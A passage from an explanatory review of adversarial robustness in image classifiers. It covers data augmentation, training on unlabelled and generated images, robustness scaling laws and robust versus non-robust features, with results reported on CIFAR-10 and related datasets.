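average ← 0.999 × average + 0.001 × current weights

They then tested the network with the averaged weights. A set of weights counts for less in the average with each later step, and after 1,000 steps it counts for about 37% as much as the newest set (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

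Without averaging, a large network had a robust accuracy of about 52.5% when trained with CutMix, slightly worse than the 53.66% it had when trained with crops. Averaging raised the accuracy to 57.50% with CutMix, but only to 54.44% with crops.

Rebuffi and colleagues argue that averaging the weights works like a vote among many versions of the model, which helps when the versions are about equally good but make different mistakes. CutMix largely prevents robust overfitting, so robust accuracy stays level late in training while individual predictions continue to change. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions from one training run that had nearly the same robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each version misclassified an average of 888 that both of the others got right.

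With crops alone, the network gets worse later in training, and averaging over too many of these versions worsens the result. When Rebuffi's group varied the averaging rate, the network trained with crops did best at 0.9925, which gives much more weight to recent steps. The CutMix network kept improving as the average covered more of the training run.

The effect on clean accuracy depended on network size. All the networks below use weight averaging, and the robustness test combines two of AutoAttack's attacks with one other strong attack.

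| CIFAR-10 network, smallest first | Clean, crops | Robust, crops | Clean, CutMix | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 50.52% | 80.57% | 52.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 52.52% | 83.35% | 54.80% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.32% | 54.44% | 86.09% | 57.50% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 86.02% | 57.17% | 87.25% | 60.07% |

CutMix improves robustness on all four networks, but it lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 to 2.6 points on the two smaller ones. Clean accuracy rises on the two wide networks. On CIFAR-100, the largest network's clean accuracy rose from 59.65% to 65.76% and its robust accuracy from 30.62% to 33.24%.

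Mixup helped much less, adding only 0.91 points of robust accuracy over crops, and stronger blending made the result worse. Rebuffi's group suspects that robust networks need fine local detail such as edges and textures, and that blending destroys this detail while pasting a patch leaves it intact.

### A gain that disappeared under AutoAttack

Tack and colleagues (2022) reported that AutoAugment could eliminate robust overfitting and greatly improve robustness without averaging. This contradicted earlier work, so Li and Spratling repeated the experiment with the same training settings and tested the networks with both PGD and AutoAttack.

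Under PGD, the AutoAugment network overtook the ordinary network, trained with flips and crops, late in training. Under AutoAttack, it finished at 48.71%, compared with 48.21% for the ordinary network with early stopping. This half-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs of the ordinary network, which was 0.57 points. On a much narrower network, AutoAugment finished at 43.28%, nearly two points below the ordinary network's best score.

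AutoAugment largely prevented the late decline, since the ordinary ResNet-18 ended training at 42.46%. But early stopping gives nearly the same benefit without AutoAugment. Using PGD scores to choose which version to keep also led to a worse choice on the narrow network, where the version that scored best under PGD reached 42.62% under AutoAttack, lower than the final version.

### Hardness and diversity

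Li and Spratling wanted to know why some transformations help and others don't, and they studied two properties separately. Hardness is how much a transformation helps the attacker. They took a model adversarially trained without augmentation and calculated

hardness = robust accuracy on ordinary test images ÷ robust accuracy on transformed test images.

The model scored 46.93% on ordinary images. Rotating the images by 3 degrees lowered this to about 45%, a hardness of 1.04. Rotating them by 31 degrees lowered it to about 15%, a hardness of 3.12.

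They then trained networks at seven levels of hardness. With some transformations, a little hardness improved both clean and robust accuracy. As hardness increased, clean accuracy began to fall, while robust accuracy kept rising because the network was overfitting less. Past a certain point both fell, even though robust overfitting kept decreasing, because the network could no longer fit its training images well and this lowered accuracy more than the reduced overfitting raised it.

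Diversity is how much the altered images vary. Li and Spratling increased it by drawing from a larger pool of transformations, moving the altered area around the image, or varying the strength of a transformation while keeping its average the same. The first two methods improved both clean and robust accuracy. Varying the strength improved clean accuracy for almost every transformation, but robust accuracy only for some.

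They concluded that augmentation should be as diverse as possible but only as hard as the network can handle. Their scheme, IDBH, combines flips, a more varied kind of crop, a random change of colour or shape, and random erasing. They tuned the strength of these together to maximise robustness. The table shows AutoAttack results without weight averaging, using the version of each network that did best during training.

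| Augmentation | Clean, ResNet-18 | Robust, ResNet-18 | Clean, narrow network | Robust, narrow network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 82.50% | 48.21% | 78.37% | 45.11% |
| Cutout | 83.35% | 49.18% | 77.65% | 45.22% |
| CutMix | 82.47% | 49.73% | 74.12% | 45.10% |
| AutoAugment | 83.41% | 49.15% | 74.59% | 42.62% |
| IDBH | 83.96% | 50.74% | 79.07% | 46.15% |

Augmentation can be too hard for the narrow network. AutoAugment lowers its clean accuracy by almost four points and also makes it less robust. CutMix lowers its clean accuracy by over four points without improving robustness. The best Cutout size is 20-by-20 squares for the ResNet-18, but only 8-by-8 for the narrow network.

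These scores are probably slightly too high, because Li and Spratling picked the best version of each network by its PGD score on the test images, when they should have used separate images. Their main claim doesn't depend on this choice. The ResNet-18 trained with IDBH had 84.92% clean and 49.99% robust accuracy at the end of training, and its robust accuracy was 1.78 points higher than that of the best version of the ordinary network.

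The scheme also raised a larger network's clean accuracy from 85.90% to 88.61% and its robust accuracy from 53.42% to 55.83%. Adding weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights, raised these scores to 89.00% and 58.16%. Augmentation therefore accounts for most of the total gain in clean accuracy and about half of the gain in robust accuracy.

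### Training on simple and complex versions together

Addepalli's group thought that complex augmentation failed because the model trains on one kind of image and is tested on another. Adversarial training makes this mismatch worse, since the attack also changes individual pixels. In their tests, replacing flips and crops with AutoAugment left a ResNet-18's clean accuracy unchanged at about 82.5% but lowered its robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.11%.

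The DAJAT method trains the network on one flipped and cropped version of each photograph together with one or more AutoAugment versions, and attacks each version separately. A penalty discourages the network from giving different predictions for different versions of the same photograph.

The most important part of DAJAT is a change to batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread. DAJAT keeps separate settings for simple and complex images, and uses only the settings for simple images at test time. When Addepalli and colleagues used the same settings for both, clean accuracy stayed at 86.7% but robust accuracy dropped from 51.81% to 43.57%. When they also removed the penalty, robust accuracy fell to 4.20%.

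They tried the same approach with other transformations on the ResNet-18. These tests used the GAMA attack, whose results were within about half a point of AutoAttack's in their other tests.

| Transformation | Clean, used alone | Robust, used alone | Clean, within DAJAT | Robust, within DAJAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 82.38% | 50.14% | 84.91% | 51.40% |
| Mixup | 79.08% | 45.07% | 85.18% | 50.18% |
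| CutMix | 79.03% | 41.57% | 82.33% | 50.90% |
| AutoAugment | 82.54% | 48.11% | 84.94% | 51.23% |
| RandAugment | 82.48% | 44.66% | 84.61% | 51.01% |
| AugMix | 82.38% | 48.84% | 84.96% | 50.40% |

DAJAT improves robustness with every transformation in the table, but most end up only about a percentage point more robust than flips and crops alone. It's also hard to tell how much of that gain comes from variety. Addepalli's group ran what appears to be the same control twice, using flips and crops for both versions of each photograph, and got a robust accuracy of 51.30% in one experiment and 49.88% in the other.

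The gain in clean accuracy is larger and more consistent. The fairest comparison is with TRADES trained for the same 200 epochs, with weight averaging and weight perturbation. On CIFAR-10, DAJAT raised a large network's clean accuracy from 85.36% to 88.71% and its robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack, from 56.17% to 57.81%. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy from 60.30% to 68.75% and robust accuracy from 28.68% to 31.85%. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, which may be why varied augmentation helps more there.

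Standard DAJAT uses two attack steps instead of ten, with a budget that grows during training. This offsets the time added by training on extra versions of each photograph. With two AutoAugment versions per photograph, an epoch took 219 seconds on the ResNet-18, compared with 228 for ten-step TRADES with weight perturbation. In the 200-epoch runs, the number of attack steps rose from two to five.

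### Matching the transformation to the data

These schemes were mostly tuned on CIFAR-10, and a transformation that suits photographs of cats and trucks may damage other images. When Rebuffi's group tried CutMix on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 92.87% to 94.52%, but robust accuracy rose only from 56.83% to 57.32%. They had expected the gain to be small because these photographs often contain several digits and a pasted patch can easily add another.

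In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested augmentation on hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow bands of light and are used to map crops and land cover. They combined adversarial training with mixup, Cutout, CutMix and AugMix, and found the results unsatisfactory. They think these methods break up the smooth spatial structure that the classifier relies on. RandAugment worked better after they removed operations that don't suit this kind of data, such as reducing the number of brightness levels. This version used mostly shifts, rotations, and changes of brightness and contrast, and they report that it improved both clean and robust accuracy on all four of their datasets.

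## How far do more data and generated data raise robustness?

Extra training images, together with larger networks and longer training, have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 57% to about 74%. Clean accuracy also rose, from about 85% to nearly 94%. The extra images can be real photographs without labels or the output of a generative model, a program that learns to produce images resembling its training data. The gains shrink as more images are added, and there are signs that robust accuracy has a ceiling well below 100%.

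### Why robustness needs more examples

Robust overfitting suggests a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that, under attack, classified almost every training image correctly but only 47% of the test images (*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, 2018). They asked whether robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, whatever the training method.

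To answer this, they analysed a simple artificial problem, the Gaussian model. Each example is a list of d numbers. Examples of one class scatter around a fixed centre θ and those of the other around −θ, with independent random noise in each number. A simple classifier reverses the signs of the second class's examples, then averages all the training examples to get one weight per number. Like the linear model described earlier, it classifies a new input by the sign of its weighted total.

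Suppose each input has 10,000 entries, every entry of the centre is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A single training example is a very poor estimate of the centre, because the noise in each entry is five times the signal. But most of the noise cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 products. The total for a new input averages about 10,000 in favour of the right class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

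An attacker moves every number by 0.25 in the harmful direction. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4.07. The attack lowers the total by 0.25 × 4.07 × 10,000, or about 10,200, and roughly half of all inputs are misclassified. If the classifier averages 25 training examples, the noise in the weights shrinks from 5 to 1 and their average size falls to about 1.17. The same attack lowers the total by only about 2,900, and nearly every input stays in the right class.

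Schmidt and colleagues proved a general version of this. When the noise is at a level where one example is enough for an ordinary error rate of 1%, the number n of examples needed for robustness lies between two limits:

c × ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ × ε²√d

Here ε is the perturbation budget, and c and c′ are constants. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so in this model learning a robust classifier for the same budget would take about seven times as many examples.

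The lower limit applies to every possible learning method. With few examples, even the best possible estimate of the class centre is small in every entry. If each entry is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from the input, and no classifier trained on only those examples can then distinguish the two classes.

The gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1. A classifier can round each entry back to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are close to this case because they are nearly black and white. Adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST digits needed for robustness, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, also reports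 that the number of examples needed depends on the distribution of the data.

As in the theory, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did in experiments on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images. The theory does not show how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need.

### Adding photographs without labels

Collecting more photographs is easy, but labelling them is expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, pointed out that robustness mostly requires a model to give the same answer for an image and its altered versions, and checking this doesn't require the correct label. Ordinary training also produces networks that are accurate on clean images, so they can supply most of the missing labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

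1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images. These guesses are known as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on both sets with TRADES.

In the Gaussian model, a robust classifier provably needs only as many labelled examples as an ordinary one. The extra examples it needs can all be unlabelled, although it then needs more of them, by a constant factor, than if they were labelled.

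For CIFAR-10, they took images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. Most images in that collection fall outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier to recognise those classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each CIFAR-10 class and removed any that closely resembled a test image.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
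|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 50,000 labelled images | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, with 500,000 more unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training on the same 550,000 images | 96.4% | 0% |

Extra data alone gives no robustness, as the last row shows. The robust accuracies are probably a little too high because they come from PGD and one other gradient attack rather than AutoAttack. However, Carmon and colleagues did tune PGD against their own network.

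They used SVHN to measure the damage from wrong pseudo-labels, because its extra images come with real labels that they could hide. With 73,000 labelled images, robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 was 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and using the real labels instead raised it to 86.4%. Clean accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.1% with pseudo-labels and 97.5% with real ones, so nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves.

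Labels also mattered little on CIFAR-10. When Carmon's group kept only 8,000 of the 50,000 labels, the network trained with the unlabelled photographs was more robust than one trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports comparable robustness from an independent study of the same question, which used a similar method and the same source of photographs.

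The photographs need to be relevant. Training still gained robustness when half of the unlabelled images were random pictures from the larger collection, but less. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images added 1.83 points of robust accuracy. It also explains that such gains can't continue forever, because each further image taken from the collection is less likely to belong to a CIFAR-10 class.

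### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures, and many other tasks never had a similar source of extra data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the photographs with images from a generative model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The rest of the method closely resembles robust self-training. An ordinary network with 95.68% clean accuracy labels the generated images, and TRADES trains a new network on a mixture of generated and real images.

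Even very crude generated images improved robustness. Gowal's group fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million blurry, unrecognisable images from these distributions. Training on batches of 80% real images and 20% blurry ones added 0.93 points of robust accuracy. This gain could not have been taken for granted, since the generator's training data was also available to the classifier, and earlier work had found that generated images made ordinary classifiers worse.

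Better generators helped more. The standard measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. To calculate it, one passes real and generated images through an existing image network, records the values in one of its inner layers, and compares the averages and spreads of the two sets. If the layer had a single value, the formula would be

FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

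so averages of 5 and 6 with standard deviations of 2 and 4 would give 1 + 4 = 5. The full version extends this to thousands of values and the correlations between them. A lower FID means that the generated images are statistically closer to the real ones.

The table shows the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million images from each source, using the best mixture for each. The network scores 54.44% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

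| Source of generated images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blurry random images | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

DDPM is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. It has a slightly worse FID than StyleGAN2, but training on its images produces a more robust classifier, so FID doesn't fully measure how much generated images help robustness. For example, a generator could achieve an excellent FID by copying its training images, which would add no new information to the training set.

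To check for copying, Gowal's group found the image most similar to each generated image and noted whether it came from the training set, the test set or the generated set. An ideal generator's nearest matches would be split equally between the three. DDPM came closest, with 29% in the training set, 29% in the test set and 42% in the generated set. For BigGAN, the nearest image was another generated one 70% of the time, which means its images were either too alike or too far from real photographs. For mixup, which blends existing photographs, the nearest image was in the training set 90% of the time, which may be why it does so little for robustness.

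The difference between DDPM and BigGAN is clearer when networks are trained only on generated images. The network trained on DDPM images reached 58.43% robust accuracy, better than the network trained on the real training set, but the one trained on BigGAN images reached only 43.34%. The BigGAN network's robust accuracy was about 52 points higher on new BigGAN images than on real ones, because it had learned a narrower and easier problem.

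The labels can be imperfect here too. The WideResNet-28-10 still reached 58.15% when its labels came from a much worse network, with 74.47% clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues also explained in theory why the blurry images work. A network of unlimited size could learn from any generator that can produce every kind of realistic image, provided that those images are labelled correctly and the generator very rarely produces an adversarial example by chance. Real networks have limited capacity, so it helps if most of their training images are realistic. Consistent with this explanation, larger networks coped much better with poor images in the experiments.

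The largest network, trained for 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images, reached 88.74% clean accuracy and 66.11% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was higher than that of every RobustBench entry that used extra real photographs.

### A better diffusion model

Two years later, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model, and kept almost everything else the same. EDM needs only about 20 noise-removal steps per image, and its FID on CIFAR-10 is 1.82, compared with 3.28 for the DDPM images in earlier work.

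Wang's group used a class-conditional version of EDM, which generates images of a given class. Each image therefore comes with a label, and no second network has to predict it. For their smallest set, they generated five million images, scored each with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top 20% in each class, which left one million. They kept every image in the larger sets.

Each training batch has a fixed share of real images, 30% when there are one million generated images and 20% when there are more. An epoch always covers 50,000 images (15,000 real and 35,000 generated at the 30% share), so it takes as long as an epoch on CIFAR-10 alone. In a run with 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, training used each real image about 400 times and each generated image fewer than two times on average.

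All the networks in this table are WideResNet-70-16s, with 267 million weights.

| Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 100 million from DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 1 million from EDM | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 5 million from EDM | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 50 million from EDM | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

One million EDM images gave almost the same robustness as 100 million DDPM images, with a fifth of the training epochs and over three points more clean accuracy. Image quality matters, as Wang and colleagues showed by giving EDM fewer sampling steps. With five steps, the FID rose to 35.54, and a WideResNet-28-10 had 88.92% clean and 57.78% robust accuracy. With 20 steps, these accuracies rose to 91.12% and 63.35%. Ten steps were enough for most of the improvement, with an FID of 2.48 and a robust accuracy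 of 62.81%.

Generating images with class labels also helped. Training on EDM images generated in 20 steps without class labels, then pseudo-labelled, gave 89.76% clean and 62.45% robust accuracy.

### Why both accuracies rise

In the last three rows of the table, the larger image sets were also used with longer training. Wang's group separated the two effects on the smaller WideResNet-28-10. They first kept training at 400 epochs and changed only the number of generated images. The "best version" is the one that scored highest on held-out images during training.

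| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best version | Robust accuracy, end of training | Clean accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | 82.59% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 87.47% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 90.58% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | 90.89% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 91.15% |

Without generated images, the network fits its training photographs almost perfectly, and by the end of training its robust accuracy is nearly 60 percentage points higher on them than on test images. Adding generated images makes the training set too large to fit this closely, so accuracy falls on the training images and rises on the test images. Robust overfitting has disappeared by 500,000 images.

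Clean accuracy improves for the same reason. An adversarially trained network has to learn the class of each photograph and of everything within the budget around it, and 50,000 photographs are too few for that, though they are nearly enough for ordinary training. Carmon's 500,000 extra photographs raised clean accuracy by about five points in an adversarially trained network, but by only 0.4 points in an ordinary one. Much of the drop in clean accuracy under adversarial training therefore came from a shortage of data. Some of it did not, since even the 93.25% in the earlier table is below the 95.68% of the ordinary network that labelled Gowal's images.

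Increasing the number of generated images from one million to 50 million added only about one point of robust accuracy at 400 epochs. Training for longer helped more. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, so much of the benefit of generated images is that they make longer training worthwhile.

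The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also became smaller. With one million EDM images, TRADES reached 92.46% clean and 62.32% robust accuracy at a weight β of 2, and 91.12% and 63.35% at a β of 5. Raising β to 8 lowered clean accuracy to 90.25% without improving robustness further.

However, with the same million images, the augmentations in the previous section did no better than plain flips and crops, which reached 63.35% robust accuracy. IDBH reached 63.24% and CutMix 62.81%. These methods seem to compensate for a shortage of images, and generated images do that better.

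### Harder image collections

The gains also appear on CIFAR-100, where a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million EDM images reached 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy. The best earlier network without outside data reached 63.56% and 34.64%. A large gain makes sense because CIFAR-100 has few photographs per class.

TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, shows how much can depend on the generator's own training data.

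| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| 1 million from EDM trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| 1 million from EDM trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

Only the middle row uses the same training data as the first, and each of its accuracies is about two points higher. The much larger gain in the last row comes from a generator trained on many more photographs, so using it is closer to adding outside data than to getting more out of the original set.

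On ImageNet the benefit has been small. Gowal and colleagues added five million DDPM images and tested at a budget of 4/255. A large ResNet-152 went from 44.44% to 45.30% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy stayed at about 68.8%. Its robust accuracy rose more, by 2.27 points, when it was trained for half as long. A smaller ResNet-50 gained 0.18 points of robust accuracy. ImageNet already has over a million training photographs, so five million more images multiplied the data by only about five, while one million multiplied CIFAR-10 by 21. The test used fairly few images, all from a DDPM-era generator, so it doesn't settle whether a modern generator would do better, but it suggests that the CIFAR-10 gains may not carry over.

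### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated how far larger networks and more generated images could take CIFAR-10. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million images of differing quality, and fitted this formula:

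L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The other quantities are:

- N, the number of weights in the network;
- D, the number of training images;
- A, which is 6.69;
- B, which is 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28;
- E, which is 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16.

Ten times as many weights cut the term with N by about 42%, and ten times as many images cut the term with D by about 41%. Neither affects E, which is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Worse images have a higher FID and so a higher E. A second fitted formula converts the loss to robust accuracy:

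robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

Bartoldson's best network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million generated images, including some repeats. The images had an FID of about 1.65.

- The network-size term is 0.059.
- The data term is 0.075.
- E is 0.561.
- The total loss is 0.695, which converts to a robust accuracy of 73.7%.

The measured accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The AutoAttack result was the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the paper came out in 2024. The formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack, so the prediction is probably about a point too low. That is still close for a network larger than any used to fit the formula.

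The law also showed that earlier work had used computation inefficiently. Wang's best network was too large for the number of images it trained on. With good images, network size and data should grow at about the same rate. Bartoldson's group trained a 79-million-weight network on more images, using as much computation as Wang's 267-million-weight network, and it reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 93.27% and 71.7%.

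About four fifths of the best network's predicted loss is E, which more computation can't reduce. With images of the same quality, a network of unlimited size trained on unlimited data would reach only about 84% robust accuracy. If the generated images were statistically perfect, with an FID of zero, E would fall to 0.48 and that limit would rise to about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times the computation used for their best network, and would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time about 3,000 years.

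The 10^30 figure is only a rough estimate. The largest run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of about four billion. The curve is also nearly flat by then, so small errors in the fitted constants would change the estimate enormously. The formula already gives about 86% at 10^25 operations, and most of the remaining computation goes into the last few points. Bartoldson's group also fitted a more complicated formula, whose floor of 0.52 converts to a plateau of about 87%.

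The stronger conclusion is that scaling up the 2024 methods gives rapidly shrinking returns. The scaling law covers one family of networks on one small image collection, and better designs or training methods could change its constants. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest testing it on ImageNet with vision transformers, a newer type of network. Researchers could also get more from each generator. Huang and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model's internal features in training as well as its images.

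### Images that no longer match their labels

A plateau below 100% might come from a flaw in the formula, or from attacked images that no longer match their labels. If an attack makes a photograph of a horse look like a dog, classifying it as "dog" is arguably correct, but the test counts it as an error.

Bartoldson's group checked the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people classified the attacked version of each image and rated their confidence as low or high, then later did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can read images, also classified the attacked versions.

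The raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on clean ones. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of its four raters classified it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, which suggests that the attack had created a fairly convincing picture of that class. In the rest, the attack had blurred or distorted the object until it was hard to recognise.

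The raters correctly classified about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images on average. Adding the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46%, close to the formula's plateau. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises estimated human accuracy to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The study is small, and its weaknesses affect these numbers in different ways.

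- All three raters belonged to the research team and had no special training for the task. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the raters got some of the clean versions wrong too, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.
- Nobody rated the 7,371 images that the network got right. The 90.46% assumes that people would classify every one correctly, which makes it too high if anything.
- Some of those unrated images might also be invalid. Removing invalid images only from among the network's failures is bound to raise its score.
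- The attack targeted the network, and an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

The agreement between 90.46% and the formula's plateau therefore only weakly supports either figure. But the study gives good reason to think that a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 images appear to show. Attacks on highly robust networks seem especially likely to do this, because fooling them often requires changing the features that people rely on.

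The same problem can arise in training. Bartoldson's group show an example in which the ten-step PGD attack used to train their networks made a photograph of a horse look partly like a dog. In adversarial training, the image would still be labelled "horse". They suggest removing such images from both the training and test data, and designing attacks that produce only images a person would still give the original label.

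## What makes a learned feature robust or fragile?

A feature is a quantity that a model computes from an input and uses to choose a class. A robust feature still indicates the right class after an attack, but a change too small for a person to notice can make a fragile feature indicate the wrong one. Researchers disagree about what causes fragility. It may come from real patterns in the data that people can't see, from the huge range of images that a network assigns to a class, or from the way networks pack many features into few dimensions. More than one of these explanations could be right.

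### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label;
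- f is robust if the average of y × f(x + δ) stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for each input;
- f is useful but non-robust if the attacker can make that average negative.

For example, an input might consist of two measurements, which an attacker can change by an L2 distance of up to 0.2. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

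| | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Average of y × f(x) | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| The same average under attack | 0.57 | −0.89 |
| Clean accuracy, using this measurement alone | 84% | 98% |
| Robust accuracy, using this measurement alone | 79% | 2% |

The second measurement predicts the class better, but its averages for the two classes are only 0.2 apart, so the attacker can move an input from one average to the other. The most accurate classifier on clean inputs uses both measurements and gives the second 40 times the weight of the first. It has 98.7% clean accuracy and 9% robust accuracy.

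Ordinary training favours useful features whether or not they are robust, so it produces this kind of classifier. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in problems like this one, adversarial training finds the true class averages but overestimates the spread around them, by the largest proportion where the true spread is small. The classifier therefore gives less weight to fragile measurements like the second.

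### Removing fragile features from the training data

If fragile features in the data make networks vulnerable, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. To test this on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 0.5. They then used it to build a replacement for each training photograph:

1. Record the values that the photograph produces in the network's last layer before classification.
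2. Pick another training image at random.
3. Change that image's pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produces nearly the same values.
4. Give the result the original photograph's label.

The replacement keeps the features that the robust network uses. Its other features come from the randomly chosen image, so they should carry no information about the label. A second set, built the same way but with an ordinary network, served as a control.

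| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images built with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.00% |

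The network in the third row became fairly robust without being adversarially trained itself. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps, or switching to a different attack, lowered its accuracy by no more than two points. The control in the last row shows that the robustness didn't come from the image-building procedure itself.

The third network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. The method also needs an adversarially trained network to select which features to keep, so it doesn't avoid adversarial training.

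### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The second experiment tested whether a network can learn from fragile features alone. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class, and used PGD to make a small change that caused an ordinary network to predict that class. They then labelled the changed image with the target class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

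In one version, they chose targets at random. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every dog might be labelled "frog". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, fish and insect.

| Training images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
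|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. If it had learned what a dog looks like from its training images, it would label test dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

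Adversarial examples may transfer between models because networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50.

People may partly perceive such patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. Their accuracy was well above chance on most of the images.

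### What the critics found

The online journal Distill published several comments on this work, and the same team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

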